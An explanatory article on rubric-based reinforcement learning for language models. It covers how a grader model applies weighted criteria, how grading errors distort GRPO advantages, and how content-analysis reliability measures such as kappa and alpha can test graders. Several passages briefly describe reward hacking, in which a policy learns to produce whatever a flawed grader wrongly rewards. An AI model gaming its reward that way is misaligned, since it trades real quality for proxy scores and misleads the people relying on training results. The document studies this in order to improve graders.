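# Reliability standards for language models that grade by rubric in reinforcement learning

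## How a language model turns a rubric into a reward

Reinforcement learning is one way to train a language model further after it has learned to predict text. The model being trained, called the policy, writes responses to prompts. A scoring procedure gives each response a number, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make responses with higher rewards more likely. In mathematics and programming, an ordinary program can do the scoring by comparing the final answer with a known solution or running the code against tests. Such a program can't score an answer about whether a set of symptoms calls for a hospital visit, because a good answer has to be accurate, complete and safe, and it could be worded in many ways.

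Rubric-based reinforcement learning replaces the program with a second language model. Each prompt comes with a rubric, a written list of weighted requirements called criteria. The second model, called the grader, reads the response and decides whether it meets each criterion. Each decision is a verdict, and a formula turns the verdicts into the reward. Much of the literature calls the grader a judge or a verifier. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) identifies a drawback of this method, which is that it depends strongly on the grader's quality. Unlike a program that compares two numbers, a language model has to interpret what it reads, so it may not apply the same rule every time.

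### From prompt to verdicts

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a rubric from its medical training data. The question describes a 65-kilogram man whose blood is dangerously acidic and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 milliequivalents but recommends about 150, because correcting too fast has its own risks. Of the seven criteria, applying the right formula and recommending about 150 each have a weight of 5. Explaining why the first dose is only partial has a weight of 4. Showing the calculation and using the patient's data have weights of 3 each, and interpreting the base deficit, a laboratory value, has a weight of 2. The last criterion has a weight of −1 and describes a fault, which is giving the full amount without mentioning the risk of overcorrection. A language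 model wrote the rubrics for all of the roughly 20,000 prompts in the set from their reference answers, with an average of 7.5 criteria each.

In training, the policy first writes several responses to such a prompt; Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16. The grader then evaluates the responses one at a time. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes as common a configuration in which the grader receives one criterion at a time and returns a short explanation followed by true or false. Under the paper's grading prompt, a criterion with several parts is met only if the response satisfies all of them, but the items in a list that opens with "such as" or "including" are only examples. A response that mentions cramps can therefore satisfy a criterion asking for side effects "such as nausea, vomiting, and constipation". Other configurations put the whole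 rubric into one call, replace true or false with a rating from 0 to 10, or leave out the explanation.

People do not do this grading themselves because there is too much of it. With 16 responses per prompt and an average of 7.5 criteria, an average prompt requires 120 verdicts, and one pass over 20,000 prompts requires about 2.4 million. Using a language model makes this affordable. *Autorubric* (2026) puts the grading cost at about $12 for a small run of 50 training steps, on a set of 402 prompts with about seven criteria each.

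A grader makes a false positive when it passes a criterion that the response does not meet, and a false negative when it fails one that the response meets. The false positive rate is the share of unmet criteria that the grader passes, and the false negative rate is the share of met criteria that it fails. Some published figures use other denominators. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compares the grader GPT-4o-mini with a panel of stronger models on medical prompts and reports 82.9% agreement, 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives. These figures add up to 100%, so they are shares of all verdicts, and the false positive rate among criteria that the panel considers unmet must be higher than 10.3%.

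### From verdicts to one number

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation*, give the reward in its usual form. Write $w_j$ for the weight of criterion $j$, and $z_{ij}$ for the verdict on response $i$, with 1 for met and 0 for not met. Then

$$r_i = \frac{\sum_j w_j z_{ij}}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

The numerator is the sum of the weights of all criteria that the grader marks as met, and the denominator is the sum of the positive weights only. A response that meets every positive criterion and has none of the listed faults scores 1. In the bicarbonate rubric, the positive weights add up to 22. A response that applies the formula and uses the patient's data, but recommends the full 780 at once without mentioning the risk, scores (5 + 3 − 1)/22, or about 0.32.

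With enough faults, this reward can fall below zero. Mahmoud and colleagues use a variant that stays between 0 and 1. It gives credit for each fault the response avoids and divides the total by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. If $P$ is the total of the positive weights and $N$ is the total size of the negative ones, the variant equals $(P r_i + N)/(P + N)$. For any one prompt, this only rescales and shifts the first formula, so both put the responses in the same order.

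Negative weights can cause errors if a criterion is worded wrongly, because "met" has to mean that the fault is present. A rubric that Gunjal and colleagues print from their science data gives a weight of −1 to the criterion that the answer "must not incorrectly assume" a certain fact about solubility. A literal grader would mark an answer that avoids this error as meeting the criterion, and the formula would then deduct a point. In the training runs that add up verdicts, the team phrased faults positively ("avoids misinformation") and gave them a positive weight of 0.9.

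Gunjal and colleagues compare two ways to turn a rubric into a reward. In explicit aggregation, the grader judges each criterion separately and the verdicts are added up. In implicit aggregation, the grader reads the response with the whole rubric and returns a single rating from 1 to 10. The implicit version gave the strongest results overall. Its relative gain over a grader without any rubric reached 31% on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The HealthBench gain should be discounted somewhat, because GPT-4o-mini supplied both the training rewards and the benchmark scores, and the policy may simply have learned what that model rates highly. The GPQA-Diamond gain is largely free of this problem because the test is multiple-choice. Separate verdicts are easier to audit, however, because a physician can check each one against the response.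 A single rating of 7 out of 10 doesn't show which criterion the grader misread or how much weight it gave to the rest.

### From rewards to an update of the policy

Most of this work trains the policy with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. The older standard method trained an additional network, often about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and takes the average reward of the responses to the same prompt as the yardstick. Each response receives an advantage,

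$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the mean reward in the group, $\sigma_r$ the standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, within limits on how far a single step may move the policy. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues point out, so the update does not single out the sentence that earned the credit.

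The advantage depends only on differences in reward within the group. Shifting or scaling all the rewards together doesn't change it, so the two reward formulas above lead to practically the same update. Grading errors harm that update when they affect some responses in the group but not others. If the grader wrongly passes every response on the same criterion, the error does no harm.

Suppose a rubric has three criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2. Response A meets the first two and scores 0.8, while response B meets only the first and scores 0.5. If these two make up the group, the mean is 0.65, the standard deviation is 0.15, and the advantages are +1 and −1, so the policy moves towards A. If the grader makes one false positive, on B's second criterion, both responses score 0.8 and both advantages are zero. The pair then provides no training signal, although five of the six verdicts were right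 and A is still the better response. A false negative on A's second criterion would have the same effect, with both responses scoring 0.5.

Real groups are larger, and in them the error affects more responses. The table adds response C, which, like B, meets only the first criterion, and response D, which meets only the third.

| Response | Criteria truly met | Correct reward | Correct advantage | Reward with the false positive on B | Resulting advantage |
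|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | first, second | 0.8 | +1.41 | 0.8 | +0.90 |
| B | first | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 | +0.90 |
| C | first | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.30 |
| D | third | 0.2 | −1.41 | 0.2 | −1.51 |

The update now reinforces B as strongly as A. It makes C less likely, even though C is exactly as good as B and received only correct verdicts.

Ties also arise without any error, because a short list of true-or-false verdicts allows few different totals. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, a response that meets only the first criterion ties with one that meets only the other two. Zhang, Li and colleagues measure ties by the share of response pairs in a group that have identical rewards. If six of eight responses get 0.8, one gets 0.6 and one gets 0, 15 of the 28 pairs are tied. They also count the groups in which all rewards are equal, which give GRPO no learning signal.

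Dividing by the standard deviation also makes the advantages larger when the rewards in a group barely vary, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. Suppose eight responses all deserve 0.8, but the grader wrongly passes one of them on the third criterion. That response receives an advantage of about +2.65, and the other seven receive about −0.38 each. If the criterion had a tenth of the weight, the advantages would be almost exactly the same. One wrong verdict can create a strong preference between equally good responses or erase a real difference between them.

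### Where the method came from

Training on a stand-in for human judgment predates language-model graders. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people compare pairs of video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and fitted a reward model to their choices, because having a person reward the system directly would have taken far too much time. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, had a language model, guided by about ten written principles, make the harmlessness comparisons instead of people. They trained a preference model on its choices, and that model supplied the reward. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, removed that intermediate step. Their grader estimated the probability that specific propositions were true, such as that a refusal contains a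 short apology, and a weighted sum of these estimates went straight into the reward. They had observed that models classify specific questions more accurately than they rate a response against a long policy document. Even so, mean accuracy on their hand-labelled examples ranged from 44% for the smallest grader to 94% for the largest.

Rubrics written for individual prompts became prominent in 2025 with HealthBench, a test for finished models. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 medical dialogues. Later in 2025, Gunjal and colleagues used prompt-specific rubrics as the reward in training. They noted that checking an answer with a program is a special case of this method, in which the rubric has one criterion. The approach has since spread. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement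 Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists 19 related methods, some of them for agents, images and audio. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites technical reports from developers including DeepSeek and Xiaomi as signs that such rewards matter in large-scale training.

### Two separate questions about the reward

Training in all these systems maximises a proxy reward, a score that stands in for the quality their designers care about. The score can differ from that quality because the grader misapplies the rubric or because the rubric leaves something out. With the bicarbonate rubric, a grader might wrongly credit the criterion about recommending 150 milliequivalents to a response that recommends 780 and mentions 150 only in passing. A response might also meet all six positive criteria and then add that the patient needs no further blood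 tests. The rubric has no criterion about monitoring, so a grader that judged every criterion correctly would still give that response the full score despite its dangerous advice.

A rubric-based reward can be wrong because the grader misapplies the rubric or because the rubric fails to describe what is wanted. Mahmoud and colleagues test for these two problems separately. For the first, they hold the prompts, responses and rubrics fixed and compare the training grader's verdicts with those of a panel of stronger models. For the second, they ask strong models to judge the same responses with and without the rubric and look for cases where the preference flips. Content analysts, who have long had human coders apply written categories to texts, treat the first problem as a matter of reliability and accuracy, and measure it partly with agreement coefficients that correct for chance. The second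 is a matter of validity, which agreement among graders cannot establish. Both problems matter more in training than in a one-off evaluation, because the policy can learn to produce whatever the grader wrongly rewards.

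## What reliability means in content analysis

Coders in content analysis read newspaper articles, speeches or interviews and assign each passage to a category, following written instructions called a codebook. A rubric criterion resembles a codebook entry because both define what counts as a case of something, and a coder or model must then apply the definition to texts its writer has never seen. Content analysts have studied for decades how this step goes wrong, and much of their vocabulary comes from Klaus Krippendorff, a communication scholar at the University of Pennsylvania.

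Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, points out that analysts cannot observe reliability directly before unreliable data cause trouble. They therefore infer it from agreement among coders who worked separately. If several people read the same texts with the same instructions and record the same things, the record probably depends on the texts rather than on who read them.

### Stability, reproducibility and accuracy

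Stability is a coder's agreement with their own earlier work, and analysts test it by having one person code the same documents twice. Reproducibility, which Krippendorff also calls replicability, is agreement between different coders who apply the same instructions independently. Accuracy is agreement with a trusted standard, such as a recognised expert's verdicts.

One criterion in the bicarbonate rubric asks for an explanation of why the first dose is only partial. Suppose a coder credits every response that contains the word "partial", whether or not it gives a reason. The same coder would give the same verdicts a month later, so a stability test would not detect the error. A second coder who insists on a reason would disagree, so a reproducibility test would reveal it. If both coders made the same mistake, they would agree, and only a comparison with trusted verdicts would reveal the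 error.

Krippendorff ranks three kinds of reliability by the errors their tests can detect. Benoit's (2011) lecture slides, *Day 3*, tabulate the ranking, with stability as the weakest evidence, reproducibility in the middle and accuracy as the strongest. A stability test detects only one coder's inconsistencies. A reproducibility test also detects differences in how people read the instructions, and an accuracy test can additionally detect errors that all the coders share.

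Krippendorff nevertheless recommends measuring reproducibility, because trusted standards rarely exist, and one that covered all the material would leave nothing to code. Reward grading has the same problem. Nobody has trusted verdicts on millions of responses, though a team can collect them for a small sample, as Mu and colleagues did with their hand-labelled examples. Even then, the standard usually consists of other coders' verdicts. Mahmoud and colleagues, for example, compare a training grader with a panel of stronger models. This comparison tests the grader's accuracy only if one already trusts the panel. Otherwise it tests reproducibility, with the stronger models as the other coders.

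### What a proper test requires

Krippendorff sets conditions for a reproducibility test, which repeats the coding process with different coders. The coders must work independently, without discussing the task, and rely only on identical written instructions. The sample must be large enough to represent the variety of the material, and Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, ask for a random sample or something close to it. The coders' qualifications must be common enough for another team to find similar people, and any training they received must be documented so that others can repeat it. Two coders may be too few when many different people will later have to understand the data.

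The restriction to written instructions matters most for rubrics. The test is meant to measure whether the words alone lead different readers to the same verdicts. If the coders also share an office, a supervisor or an interest in the outcome, that may be why they agree.

Discussion between coders inflates agreement. *Coding Schemes and Inter-Rater Reliability*, a teaching text, describes two coders who compare notes after a first round, find which distinctions were ambiguous and settle how to treat them. In the second round they agree more often, even if the codebook hasn't changed. Their new figure reflects both the codebook and a conversation that later coders won't have heard. A team that settles every doubtful case by consensus before calculating agreement can reach 100% with a very vague codebook. *The Unreliability of Measures of Intercoder Reliability* (Grimmer, King and Superti,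 2015) criticises a related routine, in which researchers improve their coding until a coefficient passes an arbitrary threshold, then resolve the remaining disagreements arbitrarily and ignore them in the analysis. The paper shows that this can severely bias the results.

Some researchers defend coding by consensus. For *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), two researchers coded everything in a shared spreadsheet and deliberately reported no agreement coefficient between themselves. They argue that a coefficient would measure how ambiguous a definition still was at one moment, and that the final definition is what matters. Instead, they compared their codes with a language model's to see whether the finished codebook worked for an annotator that hadn't helped write it. Their position is consistent, because discussion is a good way to write a codebook but agreement reached through discussion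 can't test one. *Inter-Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding* similarly distinguishes agreement within the team that wrote the codebook from replicability by outsiders, and its author considers statistical coefficients inappropriate for the former. A grader is always an outsider in this sense. If three physicians spend an hour agreeing on what "adequately explains the risk" means, the grader still receives only that phrase and not their discussion.

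### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of cases on which two coders give the same verdict:

$$p_o = \frac{\text{responses with matching verdicts}}{\text{all responses}}$$

Percent agreement takes no account of chance. Two coders who toss coins will agree on about half the responses. If each of them passes 90% of the responses at random without reading any, they will agree on 82%, because both pass a response 81% of the time and both fail it 1% of the time. *Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement* (2020) quotes the judgment that percent agreement "has no valid reliability interpretations, not even when it measures 100%". Hayes and Krippendorff accept 100% as a clear sign of reliability but find every lower value uninterpretable, because the scale has no meaningful zero. The stricter view has merit, because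 two coders who pass everything agree perfectly without having shown that they can tell a good response from a bad one.

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the shares of responses that the first and the second coder pass, and $p_e$ is how often they would agree if their verdicts were unrelated. The numerator is their agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the most that agreement could have been. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

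Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement. Its general form is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. For two coders who each give a met or not-met verdict on every response, Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, reduces it to

$$\alpha = 1 - (n-1)\,\frac{d}{n_0\, n_1}$$

where $d$ is the number of responses on which the coders disagree, $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of "met" and "not met" verdicts from both coders together, and $n$ is the total number of verdicts, which is twice the number of responses. In Krippendorff's own example, two coders called Meg and Owen judge ten items and disagree on four. Together they use one category 14 times and the other 6 times, so alpha is 1 − 19 × 4/(14 × 6), or about 0.095. They agree on 60% of the items, which is hardly better than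 chance.

Alpha also works with more than two coders, missing verdicts, and rating scales on which small disagreements should count less than large ones. It therefore suits graders that return a rating from 0 to 10 as well as those that return true or false.

With two coders and a large sample, kappa and alpha are usually close, but they differ when one coder is more lenient. Suppose two coders agree that 30 of 100 responses meet a criterion and that 30 do not, and disagree on the other 40. If each coder passes 20 of those 40, kappa is 0.20. If one coder passes all 40, kappa rises to 0.31, although the coders disagree just as often. Alpha is 0.20 in both cases because it calculates chance agreement from the pooled verdicts, while kappa uses each coder's own pass rate. Hayes and Krippendorff reject kappa as a reliability measure partly because systematic disagreement can raise it. Their objection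 applies to reward graders, since consistent leniency is one of the faults a test should detect.

### Why 90% agreement can mean two different things

The following table shows two criteria on which the same two coders have each judged 100 responses. They agree on 90 responses both times.

| | Both say met | Both say not met | Only A says met | Only B says met | Percent agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa | Alpha |
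|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First criterion | 45 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Second criterion | 85 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 82% | 0.44 | 0.45 |

For the first criterion, each coder passes 50 responses, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.80. Alpha is 1 − 199 × 10/(100 × 100), or 0.801. For the second criterion, each coder passes 90 responses, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa falls to (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44. Alpha is 1 − 199 × 10/(20 × 180), or 0.447.

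The two criteria differ in prevalence, the share of responses that truly meet the criterion. The coders' pass rates give an estimate of about 50% for the first criterion and 90% for the second. Real data show the same pattern. In *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), two coders classified 30 items on several fields over two rounds, with 0.60 as the lowest acceptable kappa. Three times, they agreed on exactly 90% of the items. Kappa was 0.526 when the category applied to 11.7% of the items, 0.609 at 15.0% and 0.706 at 21.7%, so it fell below the minimum in one of the three cases despite identical percent agreement. In *HebID* (2025), which covers social identities in Hebrew political texts, two coders agreed on 98.7% of sentences about the rare category "Ultra-Orthodox" and on 96.1% about "Socially-oriented", but kappa was lower for "Ultra-Orthodox", at 0.708 compared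 with 0.841.

Researchers disagree about whether the lower figure is a flaw in the coefficients. For *Lumen* (2021), coders marked whether a text contained certain techniques of influence. The team considered kappa overly conservative and added an index by Perreault and Leigh, partly on the grounds that traditional measures ignore cases in which both coders mark a category as absent. Kappa does count these cases as agreement, but its correction for chance treats many of them as expected. Perreault and Leigh's index assumes that chance spreads verdicts evenly over the categories, so it gives 0.89 for both criteria in the table. *Politicians vs ChatGPT* (2024), which analyses French and Italian political language, reports another alternative, Gwet's AC1, and cites the view that it works better when categories are uneven. For the criteria in the table, AC1 is 0.80 for the first and 0.88 for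 the second, so by this measure the coders did better on the criterion that nearly everything meets.

A stronger case for calling kappa's dependence on prevalence a flaw is that kappa can change even when the coders' skill doesn't. Suppose two coders each wrongly fail 5% of the responses that meet a criterion and wrongly pass 5% of those that don't, with independent errors. If half the responses meet the criterion, their kappa will be about 0.81. If 90% do, it will be about 0.61. Anyone who reads kappa as a measure of the coders' skill will therefore be misled, and comparing kappas across criteria with different prevalence is risky.

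Hayes and Krippendorff would answer that a reliability coefficient should describe the data. They require it to depend on the categories that coders actually used, and they object that indices like Perreault and Leigh's are inflated when some categories are rare. The second criterion in the table supports them. Each coder failed ten responses, but they agreed on only five of them, so we would learn little from either coder about which responses fail the criterion. The imaginary coders with 5% error rates have a milder form of this problem. When 90% of responses meet the criterion, about a third of their "not met" verdicts are wrong.

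For a reward grader, the low figure is more useful. Under GRPO, a criterion that nine out of ten responses meet affects training mainly through the one that fails, and the coders agree least on failing verdicts. But a low coefficient can result from a poor grader or from a criterion that nearly all responses meet or nearly all fail, so telling these apart also requires the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the prevalence.

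In the extreme case, both coders pass every item, so percent agreement is 100% and kappa is undefined (zero divided by zero). *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering* has one such field. It accepts 90% raw agreement in place of kappa whenever at least 85% of the items fall into one category. This rule avoids the undefined value, but it would also approve the second criterion in the table, which has an alpha of 0.45.

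### How high is high enough

Krippendorff's customary cut-offs for alpha are 0.800 and 0.667. Analysts may rely on data that reach 0.800, may draw only tentative conclusions from data between the two values, and should not use data below 0.667. Other fields are more lenient. Landis and Koch's widely used 1977 scale for kappa labels values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", so a coefficient of 0.65 is substantial on their scale but too low to use by Krippendorff's standard. Neither convention is derived mathematically. Krippendorff advises analysts in his textbook *Content Analysis* to set the cut-off according to how serious the consequences of a wrong conclusion would be, and to demand much more when lives or legal decisions depend on the result than in exploratory research. By that reasoning, a criterion about a safe dose needs a higher cut-off than one about a friendly tone, even in the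 same rubric.

A coefficient from a sample is also only an estimate. Hayes and Krippendorff illustrate this with an example in which five observers rated whether each of 40 newspaper articles about an election presented the challenger as a sure loser, somewhat competitive, competitive or a likely winner. Not everyone rated every article, so there were 159 ratings instead of 200, which formed 239 pairs of ratings of the same article. Alpha, calculated for an ordered scale, was 0.7598.

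They used bootstrapping to estimate how far chance in the sample might have shifted that figure. They drew 239 pairs at random, calculated alpha, and repeated this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results lay between 0.7078 and 0.8078. The estimated probability that the true alpha was below 0.80 was 0.9473, and the probability that it was below 0.70 was 0.0125. A researcher who needs an alpha of at least 0.80 should therefore reject these data, even though 0.80 lies inside the interval, while one who needs only 0.70 can accept them with little risk.

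Hayes and Krippendorff add that testing whether agreement exceeds chance, as many researchers do, is the wrong test of reliability, because data can be clearly better than chance and still far too unreliable to use. Their example also shows how much alpha depends on the scale. It drops to 0.4765 when the four ratings are treated as unordered categories, because most of the disagreements were between neighbouring ratings. Met/not-met verdicts have no neighbouring values, so a disagreement over a borderline response counts as a full disagreement.

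### A mature codebook with poor reliability

A large political science project found that long use does not make a codebook reliable. The Manifesto Project has analysed election programmes since 1979 to track the positions of parties. At first its members each collected their own data and relied on intensive discussions to secure reliability, according to Volkens (2002) in *Manifesto Coding Instructions*. From 1989 the project hired coders, who worked from a handbook that included a reliability test. In *The Manifesto Corpus*, Merz, Regel and Lewandowski (2016) describe how the coders split a programme into short statements and assign each to one of 56 categories. Merz and colleagues consider the reliability acceptable and credit the training, in which a supervisor gives coders extensive feedback. The data became a standard resource, and by April 2025 the project listed 785 peer-reviewed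 publications by researchers outside its core team, as Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2025) note in *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts through Natural Language Understanding*.

Nearly every manifesto had only one coder, so the data contained almost no evidence about reproducibility. To test it, Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit (2012), in *Coder Reliability and Misclassification in the Human Coding of Party Manifestos*, asked trained coders to code sample texts supplied by the project, then compared the results with each other and with the project's published master coding. *Right Domain, Wrong Code* (Li and Fang, 2026) reports that the median kappa between a coder and the master coding was 0.43 for a British text and 0.54 for one from New Zealand. It also reports that the 17 coders of the British text matched the master on an average of 47% of its 107 statements, and the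 12 coders of the New Zealand text on an average of 60% of its 72. These figures measure accuracy because they compare coders with a master version. Mikhaylov and colleagues called misclassification "a serious and systemic problem" and recommended a much simpler scheme.

The errors did not cancel out when the project added up the codes to produce its best-known product, an index that places each party between left and right. In one test that Benoit presents, the master coding gave a text a score of 25.2, on the right, while the median coder's result was about 6, close to the centre. The test was also easier than the real task, because the coders received texts already split into statements. When coders did the splitting themselves, they disagreed on how many statements a text contained.

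The project did publish a reliability figure, but it was the wrong kind. According to Benoit's slides, it was the correlation between a coder's category percentages and those of the master coding on a training text. Two coders can each put 10% of the statements into a category, which contributes to a high correlation, even if they choose entirely different statements. An average reward can hide a grader's mistakes in the same way, because false positives and false negatives may cancel out.

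The experiment used two texts and fewer than 30 coders, and choosing one of 56 categories is harder than deciding whether a response meets a criterion. Its kappas therefore do not predict how reliable rubric grading will be. The experiment does show that coders can misclassify about half of the statements in a test even when their codebook is supported by a handbook, a training programme and hundreds of publications.

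### Which conditions a language model can meet

Programs that count words give the same result every time, but language models do not always do so. In slides from 2011, Benoit still treated reliability as a problem that computers had largely removed, because mechanical procedures are repeatable. In 2025, Benoit and colleagues set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero and fixed the random seed where they could, but some models still gave slightly different results from one run to the next.

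Li and Fang measured larger changes on the manifesto categories. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 changed between 24% and 36% of the assigned codes, depending on the model and its settings, but changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. For one model, reversing the order in which the prompt listed the codes within each policy domain changed 24% of the assignments and shifted accuracy by 0.3 points. A grader with two possible verdicts would have less room for such changes than a model choosing among 56 codes, but its overall accuracy can also look steady while its verdicts on individual responses change. This matters because training uses the individual verdicts.

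Calling one model several times and comparing the answers is a popular check, but it tests only stability, because every answer comes from the same coder. If the model misreads "explains why" as "mentions that", it may do so in 99 calls out of 100, and the high agreement will show only that the misreading is consistent. Taking the majority verdict of several calls reduces random variation but doesn't correct the misreading. A reproducibility test needs different graders, whether other models or people, using the same rubric.

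Language models meet the requirement of identical written instructions better than people do, because the prompt is a complete record of what the grader received for the task and another team can reuse it word for word. Krippendorff also requires that others can repeat the coders' training. Models meet this requirement poorly, because developers rarely publish the data from which a model learned to read criteria, and a proprietary model may change without notice. Benoit and colleagues note that researchers can download and archive models with public weights, which preserves the coder even though outsiders cannot retrace how it learned.

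Independence is harder to judge. Models satisfy the condition literally, because separate calls can't exchange information. But Krippendorff also warns against recruiting coders from among close acquaintances, because they may agree for reasons unrelated to the instructions. The same may be true of two models from the same developer, or of a model and another trained on its output. A model that grades with a rubric it wrote itself is like a codebook's author acting as a test coder.

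A representative sample is affordable because a model can judge thousands of responses for little money. But the sample has to resemble the responses the grader will grade, and in reinforcement learning these change as the policy learns, so a test on responses from before training covers only the start of the run.

A team can test whether one model can replace another. In *Framing Migration* (2025), which covers British parliamentary debates, two language models and two people sorted 100 texts into four categories using the same instructions. Kappa was 0.49 between the models and 0.42 between the people. The larger model, Qwen3-32B, reached 0.69 with one person and 0.35 with the other, so its apparent reliability nearly doubled depending on which person it was compared with. Both people were co-authors of the paper, and outsiders with only the written instructions might have agreed even less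 with the models and with each other.

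## Writing a rubric as a codebook

A reward criterion is usually one sentence long, while an entry in a good codebook can fill a page. In 1998 Kathleen MacQueen and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention proposed six parts for each entry. Suh (2021) lists them in *Analyzing qualitative data*: a label, a brief description, a full description, guidelines for when to use the code, guidelines for when not to use it, and examples. *The Impact of Cybervictimization on the Self-Management of Chronic Conditions*, an interview study that follows the scheme, describes the label as a short prompt that distinguishes one code from another and the full description as a paragraph on the code's key features. Coders use the guidelines and examples to see where the category ends.

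MacQueen's team also gave advice that applies directly to rubrics. Codebook writers should never assume that something is obvious, and they should state specifically what each code does and doesn't capture. One person should be responsible for the codebook so that revisions stay consistent. Coders can reasonably handle 30 to 40 codes at a time. Teams should expect to recode old texts whenever they refine the codebook.

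### The pilot cycle

Analysts test a draft codebook before they rely on it. *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care*, a study of written answers from Korean psychiatrists, piloted its codebooks on a subset of the answers to each question. The researchers looked for neighbouring codes that overlapped, passages that were too long or too short to code, and brief answers that the definitions left ambiguous, then revised the labels, definitions and decision rules before coding all the answers.

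Such a pilot becomes a reliability test when at least two people code the same sample independently. The team lists every item on which the coders differ, finds the codebook wording that allowed both readings, and rewrites it. The team then tests the new version on fresh material, because the revised rules will settle the disputes they were written to settle. The second test also needs coders who took no part in discussing the first.

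A typical reward criterion has never been through this cycle. It is a single sentence that serves as label, definition and boundary rule, and it comes without examples. One obvious reason is the number of criteria. The medical training set that Gunjal and colleagues used has about 150,000, so no team could pilot each one by hand. A team can still pilot a sample and add any general rules it finds to the grading prompt, where they apply to every criterion. The prompt that Zhang, Li and colleagues use has two such rules, one for criteria with several parts and one for lists that open with "such as".

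### Rewriting a medical criterion

Take an invented criterion for answers about flucloxacillin, an antibiotic related to penicillin:

> Tells the patient to take flucloxacillin on an empty stomach and to get urgent help for signs of a serious allergic reaction, such as facial swelling and difficulty breathing.

The sentence contains three requirements: the response must give the instruction about food, name a warning sign and tell the patient to get urgent help. The sentence doesn't specify whether an equivalent instruction counts, or whether the response has to mention both warning signs.

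In *Analysis of Dispensing Errors Made by First-Year Pharmacy Students*, pharmacy teachers wrote a rule for marking the food instructions on students' labels. A label earned a "yes" if it told the patient to take the drug on an empty stomach, or 30 minutes before or 2 hours after food. The rule also accepts two standard warning labels, but it joins them to the wording with "AND/OR", so a marker still has to decide whether a warning label alone is enough.

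As a codebook entry, the requirement about food could look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Label | Empty stomach |
| Short definition | Tells the patient to take flucloxacillin on an empty stomach. |
| Full definition | The response gives an instruction that keeps each dose away from food. It may do so without the words "empty stomach". |
| When to use | The response gives an equivalent timing, such as 30 minutes before or 2 hours after food. |
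| When not to use | The response only states a fact about food and leaves the patient to infer what to do. |
| Examples | Met: "Take it half an hour before meals." Near miss, not met: "Food reduces how much of the drug you absorb." |

The other two requirements need their own entries. "Warning sign" applies if the response names at least one sign of a serious allergic reaction, whether or not the original sentence lists it. "Urgent help" applies if the response tells the patient to get emergency help for such a reaction. Advice to mention the problem at the next appointment is a near miss and does not count.

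The next table shows five responses on which graders could reasonably disagree under the original sentence, and the change that settles each dispute.

| Response | Reason for the dispute | Change that settles it | Empty stomach | Warning sign | Urgent help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take it half an hour before meals. Call an ambulance if your face swells or you can't breathe." | It never mentions an empty stomach | Equivalent timings count | Met | Met | Met |
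| "Food reduces absorption. Call an ambulance if your face swells or you can't breathe." | It only implies the instruction | The instruction must be explicit | Not met | Met | Met |
| "Take it on an empty stomach. Call an ambulance if your throat swells." | It names neither of the listed signs | Listed signs are examples | Met | Met | Met |
| "Take it on an empty stomach. Facial swelling can mean a serious allergy." | It meets two requirements out of three | Separate criteria | Met | Met | Not met |
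| "Take it on an empty stomach. If your face swells, mention it at your next appointment." | It recommends a doctor, but without urgency | The near miss | Met | Met | Not met |

Another team might reasonably decide that the second response deserves credit because most patients would understand it. Either rule can support reliable grading, as long as the team chooses it before grading starts.

Splitting the criterion also changes the reward. If the original had a weight of 6, the fourth response would have earned 6 from a lenient grader and nothing from a strict one. With three criteria of weight 2, it earns 4 from both. A team that considers this too generous for an answer that omits the call for help can use weights of 1, 1 and 4, so that it earns 2. If each new criterion kept the old weight of 6, the topic would count three times as much as before.

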